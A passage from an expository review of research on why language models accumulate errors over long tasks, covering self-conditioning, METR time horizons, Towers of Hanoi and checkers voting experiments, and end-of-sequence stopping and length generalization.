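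To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong, while keeping the text about the same length. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning. Because they chose the errors themselves, the experiment is strong evidence that wrong answers in the text cause new errors. A correlation alone could have arisen because some sequences of words are harder than others.

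Larger models were less sensitive to length but no less sensitive to earlier errors. With a correct history, three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but all three became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. One possible reason is that training to predict the next token rewards a model for continuing text in the same style, which after a history full of errors means making more errors.

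Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, because in this task the latest sum is all it needs from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context, and Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made mistakes while recalculating. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

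Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues used notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks to estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The notes describe what went wrong after the fact, so they are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

The error rate also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a written counter that only had to be increased by 1, and the counter remained reliable where the running sum had failed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried an exact state through 196 dependent tool calls while computing MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. The arithmetic was reliable only with repeated sampling and voting on individual operations. If step accuracy is constant,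 a 50% chance of completing 196 steps without an error requires about 99.65% accuracy per step.

### Models that think before answering

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which write a chain of thought before each answer, resisted self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not protect the Gemma models in the same way.

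Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The system also deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so earlier mistakes may have had less influence. Hiding old turns helped other models, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The injected errors were in previous answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model resists mistakes earlier in the chain of thought it is writing.

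Sinha and colleagues tested how far thinking models could get in one turn by giving them longer and longer lists of words to add up. They looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the constant error rate that would give the same length under the compounding formula.

| Model (September 2025) | Words added in one turn | Equivalent error rate per word |
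|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Newer models have replaced all four. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers.

The error rates in the table don't measure individual steps, because a network could in theory do all the additions in parallel (adding a list of numbers is in TC0), and a thinking model can group them or check its work. Sinha and colleagues therefore also asked models to multiply chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which they expected to be harder to do in parallel. The models did much better with a chain of thought, and could not multiply even two matrices without it.

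### Time horizons on real tasks

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. METR runs an agent on many tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against human completion time, and finds the completion time at which the curve reaches 50%. This 50% time horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study.

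Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the compounding formula fits these data fairly well if human minutes replace steps. An agent that has not yet failed would then have the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, which is called a constant hazard. Its time horizon would be a half-life, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not good at recovering from mistakes.

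The constant-hazard model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR measured shorter 80% horizons, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), had been fitted to the data. Here t is the time the task takes a human, λ sets the overall scale, and k = 1 would mean a constant hazard. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6. With k = 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks that are twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with a 69th under a constant hazard.

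The curve can't establish Ord's conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose an agent's success rate halves every 10 minutes on half the tasks and every 100 minutes on the other half, so the hazard is constant within each task. Across the whole set, 28% of runs fail in the first ten minutes, and 22% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten. Of the runs still going at 100 minutes, 7% fail in the following ten, because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed by then. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a hazard that rises during each task can produce the same kind of curve.

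METR's first study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure in public models. The growth in time horizons is strong evidence that newer models can complete much longer tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from fewer errors per step and how much from better planning, broader knowledge or error correction. A comparison of agent transcripts in the original METR study suggested that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

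We also can't convert a time horizon into a number of steps, because a person may spend an hour finding one idea or carrying out hundreds of routine operations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 agent actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent, and notes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. Horizons also vary greatly by type of task. METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

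Zhao tested whether a model performs the same steps as reliably when the task is longer. The model received a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply the current value by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, eight times on each version of 100 problems. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop when Zhao compared 48 steps with 96.

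The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. So measuring p on short problems and calculating pᵀ for long ones can overestimate accuracy, even when the extra steps are no harder in themselves. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, with only the numbers those steps needed. Its error rates returned to about the level of the short problems. This could be because the lists were shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was gone. In practice, the method works only if the 24th value is known to be correct.

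## Isolating and checking single steps

If a model works more reliably after a restart, we can restart it at every step and check each result before passing it on. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that needs a very long series of easy moves.

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 have to move out of the way, and afterward they have to move back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves in the shortest solution and adds one. That solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

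Finding the next move takes no search. If the number of disks is even, the player alternates between two rules: move the smallest disk to the next peg (going from C back to A), then make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. With two disks, this gives:

| Move | Rule | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | smallest disk to the next peg | 2 | 1 | |
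| 2 | only other legal move | | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | smallest disk to the next peg | | | 2, 1 |

### Failures of reasoning or of execution

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even with plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

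Some of this steepness comes from the puzzle itself. Each added disk about doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate even if the error rate per move stays the same. A model that succeeded 90% of the time would drop to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disk.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test's design. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows full solutions for at most 12 disks, and models sometimes cut their lists short on purpose. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that some river-crossing puzzles in the original study had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

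Output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Cutting the list short can't explain them either, because a shortened list would still be correct as far as it went, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. The programs show that the models knew the algorithm, but writing a program doesn't require carrying out its steps. Sinha and colleagues see the collapse as a failure of execution, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. This would also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

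However, the errors did not come at a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means it solved 95% of these puzzles, it made about one error every 600 moves, and at that rate a typical run on a larger puzzle would get past move 400 before its first error. Instead, the first error often came at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve. The moves follow the same rules at every size, so the model must have become less reliable at them in larger puzzles, much as Qwen3-8B did when Zhao gave it longer lists of numbers. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and it still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but not execution errors, because a model's most likely next token can also be wrong.

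Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation by splitting the puzzle into parts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. Short outputs alone were not enough, but the setup had no check for wrong moves, so one error in any part spoiled the rest.

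### One call for each move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the puzzle into the smallest possible steps and checked every move. An ordinary program runs the following loop.

1. The program writes a prompt with the rules of the puzzle, the alternating strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model answers with one move and the position after it.
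3. The program discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match.
5. The winning answer supplies the previous move and the current position for the next prompt.

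The state includes the previous move because the strategy alternates between rules, and that move shows which rule comes next. The model receives nothing else from earlier steps.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, and it got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. The error rates of the models they tested stayed about the same as they added disks, unlike when models write the whole solution in one text. At an error rate of 0.1%, a model making one move at a time without voting would solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, but would make about a thousand mistakes with twenty.

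The length limit discards long answers because they were often signs of confusion. In one, the model misread which disks it could move, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same arguments until it ran out of tokens. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong. These answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. More importantly, the filters reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

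### How large the lead has to be

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a vote because the wrong votes never split among several answers.

If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k votes ahead and contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Switching every vote between right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that ends in a right decision has such a partner, so the odds of a right decision are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the odds are about a billion to one.

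Over s steps, the chance of at least one wrong decision is then about s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, as long as this number is small. To keep it below a target δ, we need

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead grows logarithmically with the number of steps. With p = 0.999, a task with 999 times as many steps needs a lead one vote larger. The table lists the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of completing the whole task without error.

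| Accuracy of one answer | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The formula requires p to be above one half. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a larger lead makes the wrong decision more certain.

### The million-move run

With a required lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle correctly. This took at least three calls per move, or more than three million calls. The shortest answer in the first round of votes had 256 tokens, so the run probably produced over 800 million tokens. Listing the moves would take about 10 million tokens, and a program that prints them would take a few thousand at most. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they compared, and they estimated that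 this choice saved thousands of dollars.

Nearly all moves needed only a few votes, but move 10,241 took 18. One peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to disk 2 on top, and in many answers the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these answers put disk 13 at the wrong end of the list, which split the wrong votes between two candidates.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each test would produce about ten errors, so the lack of overlap shows that the model doesn't always fail on the same moves. But a sample of that size can easily miss a rare problem like move 10,241.

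### Why voting on whole outputs is harder

Suppose each call produces m moves and the program votes on complete lists. A list is entirely correct with probability pᵐ, and most wrong lists differ from one another, so their votes are scattered. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the correct list's only competitor is the most likely wrong list. Getting one vote for either of these two lists then takes an average of 1/pᵐ⁻¹ samples. For p = 0.999, that is about 2.7 samples for a list of 1,000 moves and about 22,000 for one of 10,000. Voting after every move avoids this growth and stops an error before later moves build on it.

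Voting frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Sinha and colleagues also held a vote at every turn of their running-sum task, and it helped only slightly. Their samples all continued the same long conversation, including any earlier mistakes, and the models had to answer without reasoning. If something in the shared text makes an error likely, most samples can make the same error. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a short, fresh prompt each time and let it reason about the move before answering. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so they don't show which of these differences mattered most.

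### What the method takes for granted

The method requires someone to have already divided the task into steps. Kar and Kumar (2025) object in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* that in real work the boundaries between steps are irregular and have to be discovered. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by Cognizant, whose lab led the project, also describes the system as executing a known plan.

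Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove this assumption in a small experiment on multiplication. gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem in two, voted on the proposals, and repeated this for the parts. As they required more votes, accuracy rose to 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% on those with two six-digit numbers. These problems are far shorter than the million-move puzzle.

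The state also has to be compact. A position in the 20-disk puzzle is always a list of 20 numbers, however many moves came before. In a mathematical proof or a large program, by contrast, the next step might depend on any earlier result.

Finally, the right answer has to be the most common one at every step, since a single step on which the model is usually wrong will stop the whole run.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

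*LEAD* found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. Checkers only move forward, either sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other color. The aim is to swap the two groups, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With 15 checkers of each color, that is 255 moves, the same number as for eight Hanoi disks.

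The study put a correct strategy in every prompt and compared three ways of using it. The model could write the whole solution at once, write as many moves as it chose and then restart from the latest position, or make each move in a separate call. Separate calls generally worked best on both puzzles. Restarting also removes the old text, so this suggests that isolating steps helps in ways that shortening the context does not. However, GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger checkers puzzles.

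On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On the checkers puzzle, it got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers per color, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%.

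Most of these errors came from copying the board, not from choosing the move. In a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Zhou and colleagues' small transformers had similar trouble copying repeated symbols. Hanoi disks are easier to copy because each has a different number. The study suggests numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

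Different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so a move's difficulty depends partly on the model. A program could use this by having several models vote on each move.

### What looking ahead restores

*LEAD* restores some of the context that isolation removes. The program first asks the model for several separate answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it asks the model to write eight moves in a row from the current position, and another eight from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move, which must win by three votes. The table shows the share of puzzles each method solved.

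| Model | Checkers per color | Moves | Single calls | Single calls with voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
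| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers per color but nearly always solved the longer one with 16. The number of steps mattered less than whether the puzzle contained a step the model usually got wrong.

Starting a move or two early can help a model get a hard step right. With 15 checkers per color, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from the position just before that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Writing further moves can also expose a mistake, because a wrong board may soon lead to a contradiction. For o4-mini with 13 checkers per color, success fell from 76% to 28% when the model stopped at the move in question, and to 0% when the vote did not combine sequences from different starting positions.

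The method uses many tokens. For that puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single calls. The method also depends on the first answers disagreeing. With 17 checkers per color, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer in every sample so often that taking 17 first answers per move would have led to almost no successes. Reaching the 80% success rate in the table required 70 first answers per move.

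### The part played by outside code

In these systems, the model only computes each step. People supply the strategy, and a program stores the state, gives the model the right inputs, removes old text and determines when to continue. The million-move run is strong evidence that a model can apply one step accurately at any point in a very long task, and that voting can make the remaining errors negligible. It does not test whether a model can find the latest state in its own growing trace, copy it completely and stop at the right time. It also provides little evidence about learning from easy problems, since Meyerson and colleagues wrote the rule into every prompt instead of training the model on small puzzles.

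A single chain of thought can't fully reproduce the vote either. A model can work out a move three times in a row, but the later attempts aren't independent because they follow the first in the same text. The restart condition in *LEAD* is closer to an ordinary chain of thought, because the model determines how many moves to write before it passes on the state. Models generally did worse in this condition than with separate calls, except for GPT-5.2 on the larger checkers puzzles.

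Voting is attractive for problems that nobody can check because the program can count votes without knowing the right answer. But to choose the required lead, Meyerson and colleagues first measured the model's accuracy on moves whose answers they knew. Without known answers, the main evidence left is agreement between samples, but on some checkers moves every sample gave the same wrong board.

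## Why traces stop near the lengths seen in training

In the million-move run, an outside program determined when the puzzle was finished. A model that writes its own chain of thought has to determine this itself, so it can fail by stopping too early or too late even when every step is correct.

Final answers often don't show whether a model stopped too early or got the steps wrong. Suppose a model has learned parity from strings of up to ten bits and now gets a string of twelve. If it writes ten correct states and stops, its answer is the parity of the first ten bits. This is correct only when the last two bits contain an even number of ones, which happens half the time. The model scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses, although every step it wrote was correct.

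### Stopping as one more token

A language model ends its text by writing a special token, usually called end-of-sequence or EOS. Reasoning models have a similar token that closes the chain of thought. The model gives this token a probability at every position, as it does any other token. In each training trace, EOS is the right next token only at the end, and the model learns to use whatever cue best predicts where that is.

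If every training trace has ten steps, "stop when the state shows that the work is finished" and "stop after step ten" both fit the data perfectly. If the traces have between one and ten steps, position alone no longer predicts the end, but "stop when the work is finished or after step ten, whichever comes first" still fits. Only a trace with more than ten steps can contradict that rule. The transformer that learned 6-step searches in the cycle task and failed on 12-step ones may have picked up a rule of this kind.

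### Training without an end marker

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, studied this problem before chains of thought became common. They trained each network twice, once with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token at the end of every example and once without it. At test time they blocked EOS and cut the output at the correct length, so the score depended only on the content.

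One task was to translate commands into actions for a robot. For example, "walk left twice" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The networks were tested on outputs longer than any seen in training, with up to 48 actions. The LSTM in the table is a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Longest output in training | Trained with EOS, stops by itself | Trained with EOS, forced to the correct length | Trained without EOS, forced to the correct length |
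|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM | 30 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| LSTM | 40 | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 22 | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer | 30 | 9% | 78% | 89% |
| Transformer | 40 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

The transformer trained on up to 40 actions was never right when it chose where to stop, but was right 97% of the time when forced to continue, so almost all its errors came from stopping in the wrong place. Forcing the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions to continue hardly helped. Leaving the end-of-sequence token (EOS) out of its training raised accuracy from 18% to 61%, so learning to stop had also made its steps less accurate. Past its training length, this LSTM tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones. Newman and colleagues found that once EOS became the most likely token, the network's internal state stopped changing.

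In another experiment, LSTMs had to close nested brackets in strings ten times longer than those in training. With up to six or eight levels of nesting, networks trained without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token scored 96% to 98%, and networks trained with one scored 68%. The second group's internal states shifted with position in the string, and their updates broke down at positions beyond the training range. Yet a simple classifier could tell from either group's internal states whether all the brackets were closed, with at least 90% accuracy on the long strings. The internal states therefore contained the information needed for a stopping rule.

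Forcing the correct length gives a network information it would not normally have, so these scores measure only whether it can produce the content. In German-to-English translation, leaving out EOS made no consistent difference, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

### Tests on unseen numbers of steps

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of operations in their letter-string task, training models on mixtures of problems with one to three operations. Models trained on only one number of operations did well on that number and failed on the others. In a separate test, they trained models on strings of four letters and tested them on strings of two to six. The models failed even on three and five letters, often adding or removing letters to match the training length.

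The second result is good evidence that models can learn a fixed length as part of a task. But neither test distinguishes stopping at the wrong point from getting a step wrong, because the scores compare whole outputs. Also, when every training example has the same number of steps, stopping by position is consistent with all of them.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments with varied training lengths. The main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by m, with m between 2 and 100. The models gave the answer directly, wrote a chain of running totals after the list, or gave a running total at each number as they read it. The longest training lists had 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers, and the test lists were twice as long. Six-layer transformers stayed near chance in all three formats, even when training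 covered every length from two up to the maximum.

In the third format, the model gives one total for each number in the list, so it doesn't have to decide when to stop. The transformers still failed, so stopping can't be their only problem. But in that format a transformer computes each total in one pass without reading back its earlier totals, so it may fail for a different reason than in an ordinary chain of thought. The accuracy figures for the ordinary chain do not separate early endings from wrong totals. The transformer also follows the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, so lists of twice the length use positions that training never covered.

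Recurrent networks were almost perfect on lists twice as long as those in training when they gave a running total after each number. They failed when they had to read the whole list before writing the chain of thought, probably because their fixed-size memory had to hold the whole list.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether a model reuses what it learns across lengths. They trained a separate model for each length, added up the examples those models needed, and divided the total by the number one model needed to learn all the lengths. A model that learns one reusable step should need far fewer examples than the separate models combined, so the ratio should be well above 1. For transformers with a chain of thought on addition modulo 5, the ratio was 0.28, meaning the single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined.

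They conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length and that these solutions interfere with one another. But learning all the lengths together is also harder. With a single length, the next number is always the same distance back and the trace always ends at the same position, whereas a model trained on many lengths has to infer both from the text. The low ratio is therefore strong evidence that these models did not learn a simple reusable procedure, but weaker evidence of interference.

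Some of the formats that simplify the lookup let transformers reach twice the training length, so near-chance accuracy at that length is not a general limit on transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* describes the overall evidence on length generalization as mixed.

### Proofs that never reach a verdict

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) counted wrong answers separately from traces that never ended. They generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with words like "and", "or" and "implies". Each statement came with a trace in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The trace either proved the statement or showed that the search for a proof had failed.

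In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements were true. They trained the models only on traces up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer traces. One version wrote the trace before its verdict, and the other gave the verdict directly. The sets of statements differed in breadth, the number of different statements of a given size, and depth, the number of proof steps. The paper's title compares broad, shallow sets to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

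The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, except for the last row, which uses the 7-billion-parameter version. The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole.

| Statements | Type | Direct verdict correct | Verdict correct after a trace | Traces without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | broad | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
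| Only "implies" | broad | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether a claim appears in an "or" list | narrow | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Variants of the pigeonhole principle | narrow and deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

On the pigeonhole statements, about half the traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without a verdict, so these models stopped too late rather than too early. The verdicts they did give were right about 72% of the time, compared with 83% for direct answers, even though the traces that ended may have been for easier statements. Raw accuracy is misleading here because 87% of the test statements were false, so always answering "false" would beat both versions. When true and false statements count equally, direct answers score 90.5%, and answers after a trace score between 34% and 59%, depending on which statements received no verdict.

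Running out of tokens does not always mean that a model failed to recognize the end. The pigeonhole examples average about 20,000 tokens, and the test used the longer half, so even a correct trace might have come close to the token limit.

Tong and colleagues also replayed 100 traces per set from a model with 7 billion parameters in Lean. On average, the pigeonhole traces were valid for the first 82% of their steps, but only 30% were valid throughout and ended in the right verdict. Wrong steps can also cause early endings. In one example from the broadest set, the model applied an invalid step, wrote that the proof was complete and stopped. The length of a trace therefore isn't enough to tell whether the stopping decision was the first error.

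A similar pattern appeared in a simpler task, where a small transformer had to tell whether one symbol leads to another in a set of B separate chains of D symbols. At distances longer than those in training, the accuracy of direct answers fell roughly in proportion to 1/B², while models that first listed the symbols in a chain stayed accurate. Direct answers had the advantage on deep tasks. Doubling the network's width doubled the depth that direct models could learn, but multiplied it by only about 1.4 for models with traces, because a longer list diluted the signal from the relevant symbol.

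In this task, listing the whole chain worked much better than stopping at the symbol in question. With a full list, the model doesn't have to decide when to stop. It also bases its final verdict on the same set of symbols at every distance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stopping decision alone matters.

### When extra steps make an answer worse

Parity needs a fixed number of steps, and one extra update can flip a correct answer. In other tasks, each step improves an approximate answer, so extra steps should be harmless if each is done correctly. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyzed when a model trained on a few such steps can continue past them.

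The task is to find D unknown weights from L examples in the prompt, where each output is a weighted sum of D inputs plus some noise. The training traces use gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero. Each step changes the current estimate s to

s − (η/L) X(Xᵀs − y),

where X contains the inputs, y contains the outputs, and η sets the size of the step. The model sees only the examples and the latest estimate, and it sees K steps for each of M training problems. Most of the update is built in. The model has to learn a D × D matrix that determines how the current estimate affects the next one.

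This matrix has D² entries. Each step in a training trace gives D equations for them, except the first, which starts from zero and gives no information about the matrix. If the prompt has at least as many examples as unknown weights (L ≥ D), training on M problems with K-step traces therefore requires M(K − 1) > D. For 100 unknown weights, just over 100 problems with two-step traces are enough, or just over ten problems with eleven-step traces. If the prompt has fewer examples than unknowns, the threshold rises to D²/L.

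Above the threshold, in the limit of large D, the model learns the exact update and can apply it beyond the training length. Even two-step traces are enough if there are enough different problems. Below the threshold, the update is wrong for some parts of the estimate. For one part z, the repeated step has the form

next z = r × z + c.

Suppose c = 0.1 and the correct r is 0.9, so z should approach 1. The table compares the correct r with two wrong values.

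| Steps | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 13,780 |

After two steps, the three rules are hard to tell apart. If r = 1, errors accumulate and the squared error eventually grows with the square of the number of steps. If r is greater than 1, each step amplifies the existing error, so it grows exponentially.

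With short prompts, adding training traces can at first make long runs worse. A model trained on very few traces adds nearly the same correction at every step. With more traces, it starts to use its current estimate, but in a way that can amplify errors. It learns the right update only with still more traces. Takanami and Pehlevan saw errors rise and fall in the same way in small attention models with fewer built-in parts.

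Earlier in 2026, *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan) analyzed a model trained without traces to predict the weights in one step, which it then applies repeatedly. With too few training problems, the error falls over the first steps and then rises, so there is a best number of steps. This number doubles each time the gap between the amount of training and a threshold halves. With noiseless data and twice as many examples as unknowns, the paper's formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training problems per unknown. Above the threshold, further steps keep reducing the error, unless the prompt contains too few examples to determine the weights, in which case the error levels off above zero.

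The researchers set the number of steps in both analyses, so all the failures come from the update rather than from a decision about when to stop. If a model's update is slightly wrong, stopping near the training length limits how much error builds up, and training the model only to continue for longer would make its answers worse.

### Stopping rules that work at new lengths

A stopping rule that reads the state can work at any length if a finished state always looks the same. This is how the slashes work in the addition format that moves digits, and the inductive scratchpad also leaves the model no step count to rely on. A countdown of remaining steps would be less reliable because, although it always ends at zero, longer problems start from numbers the model has not seen in training. Newman and colleagues suggest a checklist of the parts of the input that the output has already covered.

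Training on varied lengths helped Zhou and colleagues' counting models, but Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers failed even when trained this way, so varying the lengths is not enough on its own.

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model to stop reasoning at a set length. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes early experiments in training a model to close its reasoning after 20,000 tokens. One version trained on the closing token and left the reasoning text out of the loss. This limits compute, but the model learns to stop at that length whether or not it has finished the work.

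### Forcing a model to continue

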